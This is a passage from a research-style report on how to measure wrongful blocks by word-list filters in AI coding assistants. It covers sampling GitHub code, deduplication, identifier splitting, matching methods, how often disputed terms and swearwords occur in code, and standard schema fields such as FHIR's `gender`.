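In *The Fault in Our Stars*, Maj, Muroya and colleagues (2024) ask researchers who study code at scale to describe the population their results should apply to and give a rule for deciding which projects belong to it. They also ask researchers to explain their sampling method, argue that it gives a representative sample, and publish their data and code. For a study of filters, the population might be Python, Java and JavaScript files edited in the past year on public GitHub.

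Many researchers instead take the projects with the most stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. Of 41 conference papers that used parts of GitHub, 21 selected projects by stars and only five sampled at random. These projects are far from typical. The median Java project on GitHub had seven days between its first and latest commits (saved changes), compared with about seven years for the 1,000 most-starred Java projects.

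Sampling starred projects instead of random ones can change a study's conclusion. An earlier study had reported that Java programmers increasingly wrote long method chains, in which one call follows another on the same line. When Maj and colleagues repeated it, the share of projects with long chains rose by 13 percentage points among starred projects, but changed by −2, 0.6 and 0.7 points in three random samples. Results for a word filter could depend just as much on which projects are sampled, since old projects may keep terms such as `slave` that newer ones avoid.

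Most projects in a random sample of GitHub are tiny. Maj and colleagues suggest removing the clearly uninteresting ones, with cutoffs of 100 lines of code, 10 commits and a week of activity. These cutoffs remove 71% of Java projects and 55% of Python projects.

Such cutoffs are risky when measuring a filter because they remove small projects. Beginners use coding assistants too, and their small projects include exercises on the Titanic passenger list, which has a `Sex` column. It is safer to keep small projects and report their block rate separately.

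A random sample will also contain few projects from fields where blocks probably cluster, such as health, census statistics and fashion. Stratified sampling deals with this by dividing the population into groups, for instance by programming language and application domain, and drawing from each group. The researcher then weights each group's rate by its share of the population:

rate = Σ *W*ₕ*r*ₕ

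Here *W*ₕ is the share of the population in group *h*, and *r*ₕ is the rate in that group. Suppose health software makes up 2% of the population, and a researcher draws 1,000 health files and 1,000 others. If the filter fires on 120 of the health files and 5 of the others, pooling the two samples gives a rate of 6.25%. The weighted rate is 0.02 × 12% + 0.98 × 0.5%, or 0.73%.

GitHub records each repository's main language, but the application domain is harder to determine. Markovtsev and Kant (2017), in *Topic modeling of public repositories at scale using names in source code*, grouped millions of repositories by the words in the identifiers in their source code and labelled the 256 resulting topics by hand. The topics include genomics, commerce and personal information, which would make useful strata. Some are odd mixtures, such as one that combines chess with the data-processing system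 Hadoop, so a researcher should check a few repositories from each topic before relying on it. (Database schemas need a sample of their own, because many never appear in a source file.)

### Forks, libraries and copied files

GitHub labels a copy of a whole project as a fork if someone made it with the fork button. These copies are easy to exclude, but people also copy projects in other ways. Markovtsev and Kant found nearly 800,000 repositories that shared another project's commit history without the fork label. They then compared the words in the remaining repositories and found about 467,000 groups of near-identical ones, covering 1.7 million repositories. Many were copies of an old Linux kernel or of the same beginners' web tutorial.

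Individual files are copied even more often. Lopes, Máj and colleagues (2017), in *DéjàVu*, examined 4.5 million GitHub projects that were not marked as forks. These contained 428 million files, of which only 85 million were distinct. Máj (2023), in *Analyzing Large Code Repositories*, gives the figures by language:

| Language | Files (millions) | Distinct files | Left after removing near-copies |
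|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Java | 72.9 | 60% | 30% |
| Python | 31.6 | 29% | 19% |
| C++ | 61.6 | 27% | 13% |
| JavaScript | 261.7 | 6% | 3% |

Near-copies here are files that share at least 80% of their tokens, the names and symbols that make up a program. JavaScript has so many copies mainly because of `node_modules`, a folder in which the package manager npm stores downloaded libraries. Only 6% of JavaScript projects included the folder, but it held almost 70% of the files. Even without it, 89% of files were copies. Choosing popular projects doesn't solve the problem either, since Máj found 44% duplication among the 1,000 most-starred JavaScript projects.

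Duplicate files can badly distort a measured block rate. Suppose a sample of 1,000 files includes 400 copies of one library file, the filter fires on that file because it contains `abort`, and it also fires on 12 of the other 600 files. The firing rate is 41.2% with all the copies and 2.2% with only one. Duplicates also make the sample look larger than it is, because 400 identical files provide no more evidence than one.

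The researcher should skip generated files and vendored code (third-party code copied into a project), then remove duplicates. Skipping folders by name removes much of the vendored code. The result is worth checking by hand, because third-party and external files caused all 12 errors in Tan and colleagues' check of Linux Foundation repositories.

Removing exact copies isn't enough. *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (2018) reports near-copies in public datasets whose creators had taken steps to remove exact ones, and offers a free tool for finding near-copies. A common shortcut is to compare files by their tokens after deleting the comments, as Lopes and colleagues did in one of their comparisons. This treats two files with the same code but different comments as duplicates, even though a filter that reads comments might block only one of them.

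### Company code and unfinished code

Most company code is private, so researchers typically can't sample it, and there are signs that it differs from public code. *How are Identifiers Named in Open Source Software?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier work that found differences in identifier quality. *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* (2026) reports that the test code for SAP's database software mixed several naming styles.

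Neither finding shows which kind of code the filters would wrongly block more often. Business software may hold more records about people than open-source libraries do, which would raise its rate of wrongful blocks, but this is a guess. A company could test it by running the same procedure on its own code, and could publish only the totals.

Even a perfect sample of repositories would contain only code that developers chose to save. It would omit some of what they ask assistants about, such as error messages, half-written functions and code that they later delete. A study may also miss words that a filter has already blocked, because a developer who renames a column to get past the filter removes the listed word from the code.

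The researcher can get closer to real requests by placing a cursor at random points in each file, collecting the surrounding code as an assistant would, and running the filter on that code. The result can differ greatly from a count of files or lines. For example, if `gender` appears once near the middle of a 1,000-line file and the assistant reads the 200 lines around the cursor, the word's rate is 100% by file, 0.1% by line, and about 20% by prompt. This method is still approximate because developers don't work on every line equally often and real prompts also draw on other open files. Measuring what developers actually send would require a vendor's logs.

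### Names since the arrival of language models

Existing collections of code save work, but many are old. Markovtsev and Kant used repositories retrieved in October 2016, long before language models wrote much code. Tamura and Tsugawa (2026), in *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, give reason to think names have changed since then. They measured 27 features of naming style, such as name length and the number of words per name, in public repositories created between 2015 and September 2025.

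One study looked for projects that may have used a language model by searching commit messages for ChatGPT, Claude, Codex, Copilot and DeepSeek. Among repositories created in September 2025, those with a match had longer names in their code on average in all six programming languages studied. Python function names averaged 16.0 characters and 2.75 words in these repositories, compared with 13.7 characters and 2.45 words in the others.

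With 12% more words per name, a filter has about 12% more chances to find a listed word, if the mix of words stays the same. But the mix may change. If models write `transaction` where a person would have typed `trans`, longer names could reduce the number of blocks. Tamura and Tsugawa measured style, not vocabulary, so we can't tell from their results whether longer names lead to more blocks or fewer.

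Naming has also become more uniform. Python repositories created in the third quarter of 2025 differed from each other in naming style by 19.7% less on average than those created in early 2023. The most recent repositories in the other five languages also showed less variety, although the timing of the decline differed.

Tamura and Tsugawa don't conclude that language models caused these changes. A commit message may mention Claude because the software connects to it, and many developers use a model without mentioning it. Whatever the cause, a researcher who wants a current block rate should sample recent repositories and report them separately from older ones. It also makes sense to limit how many come from one team, because in five of the six languages, repositories whose owners were closer in GitHub's network of collaborators had more similar naming styles.

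### Splitting a name into words

Once the sample is ready, the researcher extracts the identifiers and splits them into subtokens. The main conventions are snake_case, which joins words with underscores, and camelCase, which starts each new word with a capital letter. A basic splitter needs only a few rules:

```
split(name):
    break at every character that is not a letter or digit
        trans_id   -> trans, id
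    break between a lower-case letter and a capital
        compMan    -> comp, Man
    break before the last capital in a run if a
    lower-case letter follows it
        HTTPServer -> HTTP, Server
    break between letters and digits
        sex2       -> sex, 2
    if a long piece is not in the dictionary:
        try a trained splitter and mark the result uncertain
    return the pieces in lower case, plus the original name
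```

The rule for runs of capitals handles acronyms but not their plurals. It splits `userIDs` into `user`, `i` and `ds`. A short list of exceptions can fix the common cases.

No single way of handling digits is correct for every name. *Understanding Digits in Identifier Names* (2022) gives the example of `service2WsdlResource`, which the splitter Ronin divides into `service`, `2`, `Wsdl` and `Resource`. But in *On the Generation, Structure, and Semantics of Grammar Patterns*, Newman, AlSuhaibani and colleagues (2020) had to rejoin `IPV4`, an internet standard, after a splitter separated the 4. Splitting off digits is usually better for matching against a word list, since a filter looking for the exact word `sex` would otherwise miss `sex2`.

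Markovtsev and Kant show that such rules work on a large scale. They started with 402.6 million source files, after excluding vendored and generated code. They used Pygments, a program that colours code for display, to separate names from comments, keywords and other text. Splitting the names by convention gave them 17.28 million distinct words, each stored with its programming language and frequency in each repository. A researcher could use these data to count the repositories that contain `kill`, but not the files or requests that do.

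Some choices made in preparing the data also suit the study of topics better than the study of filters. The splitting code joins any piece shorter than three letters to the next piece, so `wdSize` produces both `size` and `wdsize`, and a counter called `s_hit` produces both `hit` and a swear word. Markovtsev and Kant later cut the endings off longer words, removed near-identical repositories, and dropped words that occurred fewer than 20 times. Only 2 million distinct words remained, and the final list is a poor source of rare insults.

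### How accurate the splitters are

Rules based on capitals and underscores can't split a name such as `httprequest`. *Splitting source code identifiers using Bidirectional LSTM Recurrent Neural Network* (Markovtsev, Long and colleagues, 2018) estimates that such rules fail on up to 7.5% of identifiers and leave some words unsplit in 15% of the rest, which together make up to about a fifth of all identifiers.

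More advanced splitters use word frequencies to choose between possible splits. Samurai was an early example. Ronin, part of a free package called Spiral, combines frequencies with an English vocabulary and hand-written rules. *Can Identifier Splitting Improve Open-Vocabulary Language Model of Code?* (2022) describes Ronin as the state of the art. Newman and colleagues split identifiers with Spiral but still asked their annotators to correct its mistakes.

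Markovtsev and colleagues trained a neural network to split names into words. They took 34.9 million names that were easy to split, removed the capitals and separators, and had the network learn to put the boundaries back. On names it had not seen, 95% of its splits were correct and it found 96% of the true boundaries. The best of the simpler methods based on word frequencies scored 93% and 89%.

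These scores may be too high for real names without separators. The correct answers came from the programmers' own capitals and underscores, and people who leave those out may choose different kinds of names. Names with more boundaries are also more likely to contain an error. If each split has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, a name with three boundaries has an 86% chance of being split correctly.

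A splitting error matters much more when it creates a word on the filter's list. For example, `expertsexchange` can become "experts exchange" or "expert sex change". A researcher should therefore split a few hundred names from the sample by hand to estimate the general error rate, and check every match that depends on an uncertain split.

### Three ways to match a word

A filter can match a listed word anywhere in the text (substring matching), only between regular-expression word boundaries (word-boundary matching), or only when it is a complete subtoken (exact matching). The table shows the results of all three methods on twelve names, ignoring capitalization, with a list that contains "ass", "kill", "man", "sex" and "trans".

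| Name | Listed word | Substring | Word boundary | Exact subtoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `manifest` | man | Fires | – | – |
| `assertEqual` | ass | Fires | – | – |
| `hasSession` | ass | Fires | – | – |
| `sextant` | sex | Fires | – | – |
| `skillLevel` | kill | Fires | – | – |
| `transaction` | trans | Fires | – | – |
| `trans_id` | trans | Fires | – | Fires |
| `compMan` | man | Fires | – | Fires |
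| `killProcess` | kill | Fires | – | Fires |
| `user_sex` | sex | Fires | – | Fires |
| `sex` | sex | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| `dumbassUser` | ass | Fires | – | – |

Substring matching flags every name that contains a blocked string, even harmless names such as `manifest` and `sextant`. This mistake is called the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose residents could not open accounts with the internet provider AOL in 1996 because the town's name contains an obscene word. Code is especially prone to this because programmers join words without spaces. For example, names for yes-or-no values often begin with `has`, and any that continue with an S, such as `hasSession`, contain "ass".

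Exact matching avoids all of these accidental matches but still flags five names that are probably legitimate. `trans_id` is likely a transaction number, and `compMan` a component manager. `killProcess` uses a standard technical term, and the two `sex` fields could belong to a medical record. Splitting isolates the right word in each name but doesn't show what it means.

Exact matching also misses `dumbassUser`, the only insult in the table, because `dumbass` is a different word from `ass`. The vendor could add `dumbass` to the list, but would have to do the same for every other compound.

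Word-boundary matching seems to do best, with a single wrongful block, because it misses nearly every listed word inside a longer name, including real insults such as the one in `user_moron`. It would also block the comment "kill the process" and the setting `kill-timeout`, but not `kill_timeout`, because it treats a hyphen, but not an underscore, as the edge of a word. A test of identifiers alone would miss both of these blocks and make the rule look almost harmless.

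Twelve hand-picked names can't give a rate, but we can run both rules over a sample of ordinary code and count the names that substring matching flags and exact matching doesn't. Most of these are accidental letter matches. After a hand check to remove compounds such as `dumbassUser`, the count is the number of wrongful blocks that better splitting could prevent.

The result also depends on naming conventions. Complaints about Copilot suggest that its filter split names at underscores, and such a filter might find `trans` in `trans_id` but not in `transId`. In a 2014 study of popular projects, Wang and colleagues found underscores between the words of 44% of identifiers in ten C projects, compared with 0.4% in 24 Java projects. The exact shares may not hold today, but the gap is large enough that the same filter could interrupt C programmers far more often than Java programmers.

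### Telling a verb from a noun

Exact matching still catches listed words used in a different sense, and a word's part of speech can help identify some of these cases. Newman and colleagues labelled the part of speech of each word in 1,335 identifiers from 20 open-source systems. They call the resulting sequence of labels a grammar pattern. The pattern for `GetUserToken`, for example, is verb, modifier, noun.

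The patterns vary with the identifier's role. Function names tend to contain a verb, while the most common pattern for parameters, the values passed to a function, is a modifier followed by a noun (46%). Of the 24 parameters with a verb, 22 held yes-or-no values, as a setting called `kill_on_exit` would.

A filter could use part of speech to judge a word like "screw". In `screwCount` it is a modifier, and the program probably counts hardware. In `screwUsers` it is a verb, and the name is probably rude. But a robot's code might have a function called `screwLid`, where the verb is harmless. Part of speech is even less useful for `sex` or `moron`, which are nouns in both acceptable and offensive names. It also can't be used to determine whether `trans` stands for transaction or translation, since both are nouns.

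Automatic labelling introduces more errors. Swum, a program designed for identifiers, labelled 61% of variable names as a modifier followed by a noun, while the human annotators gave 43% that label.

Connecting words may offer another clue. *On the Structure and Semantics of Identifier Names* (Newman, Peruma and colleagues, 2025) studies names such as `warn_if_error`, in which "if" shows that the program acts under a condition. The same word in `kill_if_idle` suggests that the target is a process. But few names contain such clues, since prepositions and conjunctions made up less than 3% of the words in the 2020 data.

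Given these limits, grammar is more useful for organizing the annotators' work than for deciding whether a block is wrong. Sorting matches by grammatical pattern would group function names like `killProcess` and `killThread`, so annotators could apply one rule to them and spend more time on the names that don't fit a pattern.

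## How often listed words appear in identifiers and comments

The number of wrongful blocks depends heavily on how often listed words appear in ordinary code. Researchers have done large-scale counts of technical terms that some people want to replace, such as `master`, and of words that are offensive in everyday speech. They chose the word lists themselves, and no vendor has published its current list. The counts therefore show how often a filter using the same words would fire, not how often any real filter does.

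### A scan of 461 repositories

The most detailed count of disputed terms comes from the 2026 study of Linux Foundation projects by Tan and colleagues, who built a scanner called NISCAN for it. Twelve of the foundation's sub-foundations publish lists of their official repositories. The study covers every repository on those lists with at least 50 commits, five contributors, 50 kilobytes of source code and an update in the past two years. It excludes forks, archived projects and repositories that contain only documentation.

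Of the 461 remaining repositories, 231 belong to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, whose projects mostly help companies run software across many servers. `master` has long been a standard term in that field, so the results may not apply to GitHub as a whole. The Linux kernel is not among the 461, because the Linux Foundation hosts it directly.

NISCAN searches for the terms that the Inclusive Naming Initiative wants replaced. The initiative's *Language recommendation lists* sort these into three tiers, from "Replace Immediately" down to terms that projects should consider replacing. A separate list holds terms that the initiative reviewed and decided to leave alone.

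The scanner works in three steps:

1. **Parse.** NISCAN parses source files in ten programming languages, so it can tell identifiers from comments and string literals. It reads documentation and configuration as plain text.
2. **Match.** It splits identifiers into subtokens and looks for exact matches. In other text, it looks for whole words and phrases.
3. **Filter.** It ignores accepted words such as "mastermind" and skips third-party libraries, generated files, licences and changelogs.

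In etcd, a database that many server systems use to store their settings, NISCAN splits the identifier `HostWhitelist` into `host` and `whitelist` and reports a match. It also reports the configuration key `host-whitelist` and the comment that documents `HostWhitelist`. Because it checks for common variants of each term, it also reports "white list", written as two words, in a help message.

NISCAN skips libraries and licences, which makes sense in a study of how projects choose names. A filter in a coding assistant has no such exception, and a developer who opens a library file may send its contents to the filter. Real prompts could contain listed words that NISCAN leaves out.

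### Two words make up most of the matches

Tan and colleagues found 133,541 matches, or 290 per repository on average. Two words account for 82.5% of them.

| Term | Repositories with the term | Share of all matches | Number of matches | Tier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| `master` | 431 | 64.3% | 85,823 | 1 |
| `abort` | 296 | 18.2% | 24,354 | 1 |
| `whitelist` | 200 | 6.3% | 8,356 | 1 |
| master/slave | 97 | 5.3% | 7,098 | 1 |
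| sanity check | 222 | 3.9% | 5,217 | 2 |
| man in the middle | 59 | 0.4% | 577 | 3 |
| end of life | 50 | 0.4% | 528 | 3 |
| segregate | 51 | 0.3% | 436 | 2 |
| Nine other terms | – | 0.9% | 1,152 | – |

At least one listed term appears in 446 of the 461 repositories (96.7%), and 289 (62.7%) have at least one top-tier term in an identifier. These figures are a poor guide to how often a filter would interrupt anyone, because a project with a single `master` in its instructions counts the same as one with thousands.

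NISCAN's precision was 95.2% overall, and the annotators found no errors in 62 matches of top-tier terms in identifiers. But a match counted as correct whenever the listed term appeared in the project's own text, even if a filter should not have blocked it.

`abort` is the clearest example. In C, `abort()` is the standard library function that ends a program abnormally, and programmers who need it have to use that name. JavaScript programmers cancel network requests with a standard object called `AbortController`. The Inclusive Naming Initiative suggests replacements such as "cancel" and "halt", which may work in comments but not in code that uses this function or object. The initiative puts `abort` in its top tier, even though its second tier is partly for terms "deeply embedded in low-level systems", which describes `abort` well. A vendor that blocked the whole top tier would block a lot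 of code that programmers can't rewrite to avoid the listed terms.

If `abort` counts as an ordinary technical word, 18.2% of firings would be wrong under the strict labelling policy, and nearly all firings would be wrong under the lenient one. Many developers might prefer the lenient policy, since respondents to Tayeb and Alahmadi's survey reported, on average, little harm at work from such terms.

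### Identifiers, comments and documentation

Identifiers contain 31.9% of the matches. Documentation contains 28.9%, configuration 15.0%, string literals 14.5%, comments 9.2% and file names 0.6%.

In source files, listed terms appear in identifiers more than three times as often as in comments. This makes blocks more disruptive, because identifiers are harder to reword than comments. A filter test that covers only identifiers would miss the 43% of matches in source files that occur in comments and string literals.

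A few very large repositories dominate these totals. By number of repositories, listed terms are most common in documentation, where 87.6% of repositories have at least one, while 64.4% have one in an identifier.

Tan and colleagues give two sets of figures for terms that appear only outside identifiers. They looked at 1,558 pairs of a repository and a term that appears in it. They report in one passage that the term appears only outside code in 52.6% of the pairs and only in code in 4.6%, but in another they give these shares as 62.3% and 2.2%. They also say that 86.5% of repositories with a match have at least one term that appears only outside code, and later give 93.3%.

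The lower figures may count only comments and documentation as "outside code", while the higher ones add string literals, configuration and file names. The arithmetic is consistent with this, but the paper uses the same label for both and doesn't explain the difference. Under either definition, a search of identifiers alone would miss more than half of the pairs. The 93.3% can't be the share of repositories with no listed term in any identifier, because 64.4% have one. The two figures overlap because a repository can have `master` in its function names and "end-of-life" only in its documentation.

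### Differences between domains and languages

Tan and colleagues used keywords to sort the repositories into six domains, with 18% left over as "Other". They then compared the number of matches in identifiers, adjusting for programming language, size, activity and popularity.

| Domain | Matches compared with "Other" |
|---|---:|
| Machine learning and data | 7.3 times |
| Networking and systems | 5.2 times |
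| Infrastructure and orchestration | 5.0 times |
| Web and applications | 3.7 times |
| Observability and security | 3.4 times |
| Developer tools and libraries | 0.37 times |

The likely reason is that the listed terms name things these projects deal with. Traditionally, software that copies a database across several machines has a master and slaves, and a firewall has a whitelist. A filter with this list would bother some developers daily and others almost never. Matches are uneven even within a domain. The median web project has none in its identifiers, although web projects have 3.7 times as many as "Other" after adjustment.

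The rate of identifier matches also varies by programming language. The median Rust project has 1.3 matches per megabyte and the median C++ project 0.6, while the medians for Go and several other languages range from 0.09 to 0.15.

The most common term also varies by language. `abort` makes up 73% of identifier matches in JavaScript and TypeScript packages and 71% in Rust packages, while `master` is the most common term in Go (64%) and Python (65%). Master-slave terms account for 27% of matches in Java and no more than 4% in any other group. Deleting `abort` from the list would therefore remove most identifier matches in JavaScript, TypeScript and Rust packages, but not in Go or Python packages.

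### The decline since 2019

Old counts of disputed terms are probably too high for today's code. Tan and colleagues scanned 169 repositories that already existed in 2018, checking each one as it stood at the end of every year. They found 1.18 matches per 1,000 identifiers before 2020 and 0.62 from 2022 onwards, a fall of about 47%. Of the 169 repositories, 125 showed a decrease.

Nearly all of the fall came in 2020 and 2021, when GitHub changed its default branch name from `master` to `main` and the Inclusive Naming Initiative began. The rate has stayed at about 0.60 since then. The remaining terms may be harder to remove because other programs depend on them, but the data are also consistent with a loss of interest in removing them.

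A common shortcut, searching a project's history for the date each remaining term was added, gives the opposite result. On the same repositories, it shows a 2.7-fold increase because it misses terms that developers added and later deleted. Scanning full snapshots is a better way to track how often a filter would fire.

These scans cover code already in a repository, so they are most relevant to a prompt filter. An output filter checks what the model writes, and models may choose different words. To test this, Tan and colleagues drew 18 of the 2,371 functions in their collection whose names contain a top-tier term. They hid the term wherever it occurred and asked four leading models from mid-2026 to guess the missing word from the rest of the code.

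The models' first guess was the original term in 15 of 56 attempts (27%), excluding the four `abort` functions, though 18 functions are too few to estimate a rate. None of the four models guessed "whitelist" first for `IsHostWhitelisted`, and models often chose "allowlist" or "allow" in similar functions. All four guessed "slave" for `i2c_slave_init_helper`. I2C is a standard way of connecting chips, and "slave" is the established name for the device that responds. An output filter with this list would block code less often than the existing code suggests, but many of the blocks would affect hardware code, where a different word would be confusing.

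### The chance of a match in one suggestion

We can turn the density of 0.62 matches per 1,000 identifiers into a rough chance that a filter fires. If matches were independent, a piece of code with *n* identifiers would contain at least one match with probability

1 − (1 − 0.00062)ⁿ

For a hypothetical filter that uses the list, the estimated chance of a match is about 1.2% for a suggestion with 20 identifiers and about 27% for a file with 500. The list is a naming guideline, and there is no evidence that any vendor uses it to block code.

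The 0.62 is also ambiguous because Tan and colleagues divide the number of matches by the number of identifiers without saying whether the matches include those in comments, documentation and other text. If they do, and if the shares from the full set of 461 repositories apply, only 31.9% of the 0.62 comes from identifiers. The estimate also depends on whether the filter reads comments and string literals. The table shows all four combinations, still assuming independence.

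| What the 0.62 counts | What the filter reads | Matches per 1,000 identifiers | Chance for 20 identifiers | Chance for 500 identifiers | Chance for 500, without `master` and `abort` |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Identifiers only | Identifiers | 0.62 | 1.2% | 27% | 5% |
| Identifiers only | Identifiers, comments, strings | 1.08 | 2.1% | 42% | 9% |
| All text | Identifiers | 0.20 | 0.4% | 9% | 2% |
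| All text | Identifiers, comments, strings | 0.34 | 0.7% | 16% | 3% |

The last column assumes that removing the two words would eliminate 82.5% of matches everywhere, as it would across the whole collection. For a 20-identifier suggestion in the first row, the chance of a match would drop from 1.2% to 0.2%. Removing the two words would therefore reduce matches more than the halving of density between 2019 and 2022 did. Many projects would still be affected, because "sanity check" alone appears in 222 of the 461 repositories.

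All these chances are probably too high, because matches cluster. A file that mentions `master` once is likely to mention it again, so the same number of matches affects fewer files. In general,

share of files with a match = average matches per file ÷ average matches per affected file

At 0.62 matches per 1,000 identifiers, a file with 500 identifiers has 0.31 matches on average. *GitHubInclusifier* (Todd, Grundy and Treude, 2024) gives a rough idea of how many matches an affected file contains. It scanned four popular projects for a different list of terms and found `master` 68 times in 20 files, or 3.4 times per affected file. With that much clustering, about 9% of 500-identifier files would have a match, compared with 27% if matches occurred independently.

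Matches also cluster by project. Suppose a megabyte of source code contains 20,000 identifiers, a low guess that allows 50 characters for each. A rate of 0.62 per 1,000 would then mean about 12 matches per megabyte, and even 0.20 would mean four. The median Rust project has 1.3 per megabyte, and the medians for other languages are lower still. So unless the study's megabyte counts include much besides source code, a few projects with many matches are pulling the average well above the level of a typical project.

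### A longer list of disputed terms

The choice of word list affects these results at least as much as the choice of code. Todd and colleagues searched their four projects for more than 100 words and phrases and found 451 whole-word matches. The most common were `normal` (80), `disabled` (69), `master` (68), `special` (50) and `kill` (45). The word `master` made up 15% of these matches, compared with 64% in the Linux Foundation study.

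Todd and colleagues checked the 451 matches by hand and judged them all to be true positives. As with NISCAN, this means only that the search found words on the list. In software, `disabled` usually describes a button or feature that is switched off, so a filter that blocked it would interrupt almost anyone building a user interface.

Some matches were in text that the developers couldn't sensibly change. Eleven were in a Bitcoin wallet's `bip39-wordlist.txt`, a standard list of words from which wallets build recovery phrases. A wallet with a different word in its list might fail to recover a user's money. Another 17 were in licence files. Together these make up 6% of the matches, and blocking them wouldn't be useful under any labelling policy.

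The tool's substring search found 3,283 matches in the same projects, largely because "change" contains "hang". A filter that combined a long word list with substring matching would be unusable for programming.

### Swearwords and slurs

Offensive words are closer to what vendors say they want to stop, but there is less evidence about how common they are in code. The best-known figures come from Strehmel (2023), *Is there a Correlation between the Use of Swearwords and Code Quality*, a bachelor's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology that compared about 3,800 C repositories containing swearwords with about 7,600 others. The relative sizes of these two groups don't show what share of C projects contain swearwords.

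Strehmel found the 3,800 projects by searching GitHub for words from a dictionary of over 300 swearwords. Their number therefore reflects the search, which GitHub limited to 1,000 results per query, and not the share of projects that contain swearwords. The thesis's abstract describes the other 7,600 as free of swearwords, but according to its methods chapter they may contain some too, since they only had to contain C code, be of a manageable size and have at least four stars.

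Strehmel could have provided a prevalence figure, at least for C projects with a few stars, by reporting how many of those 7,600 repositories contained a swearword. An optimized version of the search checked two repositories in 8 seconds, and at that speed all 7,600 would take about eight hours. The results would still need to be checked by hand, because the thesis's matching rules count names like `bosShitPoints`, which might hold the hit points of a boss in a game.

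The thesis found that the repositories with swearwords scored slightly higher for following coding standards, at 5.87 out of 10 compared with 5.41. This suggests that swearwords aren't confined to careless projects that a vendor could ignore, though it doesn't show that swearing improves code, because the two groups came from different kinds of search.

Counts from a single project are complete but may not be typical. Linux Magazine's *Expletives Not Deleted* cites a count that found almost 50 uses of "fuck" and 180 of "bastard" in the Linux kernel. The kernel has many millions of lines, so only a small fraction would trigger a filter for these words.

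*The Landscape of Toxicity* (Sarker, Turzo and Bosu, 2025) used a much better sample, a stratified random sample of 2,828 GitHub projects, and found that profanity was the most common kind of toxicity. However, it studied the comments developers write to each other about proposed changes, where people may swear more freely than in the code itself.

*What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an analysis of the text used to train language models, provides the closest thing to a prevalence figure for code. It covers The Stack, a collection of more than 500 million code files from GitHub. A search for potentially offensive words found at least one in 1.85% of the files. A toxicity classifier, trained on text from Wikipedia and Twitter, flagged 1.16%.

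Code contains fewer listed words than most web text. The same list matched 13.8% of documents in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and 7.88% in RedPajama, a mixed collection. But the 1.85% rate for code is still high for a filter that developers encounter all day. An assistant that read 50 unrelated files would have a 61% chance of finding at least one listed word. The chance would be lower for 50 files from the same project, since swear words are much more common in some projects than in others.

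The 1.85% measures how often this list matches, not how often it wrongly blocks code. The list contains words that are only possibly offensive, and nobody labelled the matches to see which were slurs, jokes, technical terms or entries in a profanity filter. The collection also includes many files that no developer would ask an assistant about, such as auto-generated metadata for the Unity game engine. Many of those files are only 20 tokens long, so they probably lower the rate.

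This collection also allows a much larger test of clustering. *What's In My Big Data?* reports about 59 potentially offensive words per million tokens and an average file length of 2,800 tokens, which works out at 0.16 words per file. If the words were spread evenly, about 15% of average-length files would contain at least one. Only 1.85% of files contain any, so those files must contain about nine each on average. The median file has only 430 tokens, so very long files explain part of this clustering. If the disputed terms in the Linux Foundation projects clustered as strongly, the 27% estimate for a 500-identifier file would fall to about 3%.

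Neutral words for minority groups appear 228 million times in The Stack, compared with 89 million times for potentially offensive words. If a vendor added the neutral words to its list, as complaints about Copilot suggest GitHub may have done with some of them, the filter would find about three and a half times as many matches.

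## Words that database schemas cannot avoid

Schema fields are hard to rename because other programs, and sometimes other organizations, refer to them by name. Some names that a filter might block, including `gender` and `race`, also come from published standards. A developer who picks a different name loses compatibility with systems that follow the standard.

### Names that come from standards

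Health software has the clearest examples. Many hospitals exchange records in FHIR, a data format from the standards body HL7. FHIR's Patient record has a `gender` field, which HL7 defines as the patient's gender "for administration and record keeping purposes". The field accepts four case-sensitive codes: `male`, `female`, `other` and `unknown` (HL7, 2023). HL7 marks the codes as normative, meaning it intends to keep them stable, and its draft of the next version keeps all four. A program that calls the field `pt_code`, or fills it with `Male`, produces an invalid record.

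HL7 Europe's data model for cancer patients adds a machine-checkable rule that `gender` must have a value unless the record contains an extension called `recordedSexOrGender`. Both ways of satisfying the rule use the word "gender", and the second also uses "sex".

Medical researchers often copy hospital data into OMOP, a standard database layout that lets them run the same query at many hospitals. HL7's *FHIR to OMOP FHIR IG* lists `gender_concept_id`, `race_concept_id` and `ethnicity_concept_id` as mandatory columns of OMOP's Person table. Six more columns, such as `race_source_value`, hold the original data, according to *CDM Table* from OHDSI, the research network that maintains OMOP. A list containing "gender", "race" and "ethnicity" could therefore block nine columns in this one table.

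Developers have to use these names even when they don't describe the data well. According to Vanderbilt's copy of the *OMOP Common Data Model Documentation* for version 5.3.1, `gender_concept_id` should hold biological sex at birth, not gender identity. UCLH CRIU, an informatics unit at a London hospital trust, stores patients' ethnicity in `race_source_value` and leaves `ethnicity_source_value` empty, probably because OMOP's ethnicity field follows the US government's standards on race and ethnicity, which don't fit British categories.

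Those standards also govern the US census. The 1997 version treats "Hispanic or Latino" as an ethnicity, separate from races such as "White" and "Black or African American". A 2024 revision merged the two questions into one, but OMOP still has separate columns. Software that handles census data needs the category names as well as the field names, so a filter that ignored the `race` column could still block the code because of a string literal.

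Some standards specify a column's values but not its name. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Codes for the representation of human sexes* (2022) provides a language-independent numeric code: 0 for not known, 1 for male, 2 for female and 9 for not applicable. A word list won't match anything in a column of these digits, but the code that displays a 2 on screen still has to include the word "female".

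eHealth Suisse's *DocumentEntry.sourcePatientInfo.PID-8* (2019) takes its four permitted values for a patient's gender from an annex to a Swiss federal ordinance on electronic patient records. The field name, `PID-8`, would pass any word list, but the values belong to a code system called `administrative-gender`.

### What renaming costs

A team could use a neutral name in its own database and translate it to `gender` when sending data elsewhere. *An Empirical Analysis of the Co-evolution of Schema and Code* (Qiu, Li and Su, 2013) gives some idea of how much code might have to change with the schema. The study followed ten open-source database applications, including the software behind Wikipedia, and counted the lines of code that changed in the same revision as the schema. Each application's average was between 7 and 120 lines per schema change. The medians were only 1 to 9 lines, so a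 few large changes pulled the averages up.

These figures cover every kind of schema change, and column renames made up only 1.3% to 5.1% of changes in each application. *Verifying Equivalence of Database-Driven Applications* (2017), which examined 100 web applications, doesn't count renaming among the changes that require significant rewriting. But *An Empirical Study on the Characteristics of Database Access Bugs* (2024) cites earlier research that found changes to the code linking a program's classes to its database tables were more scattered than changes to regular code.

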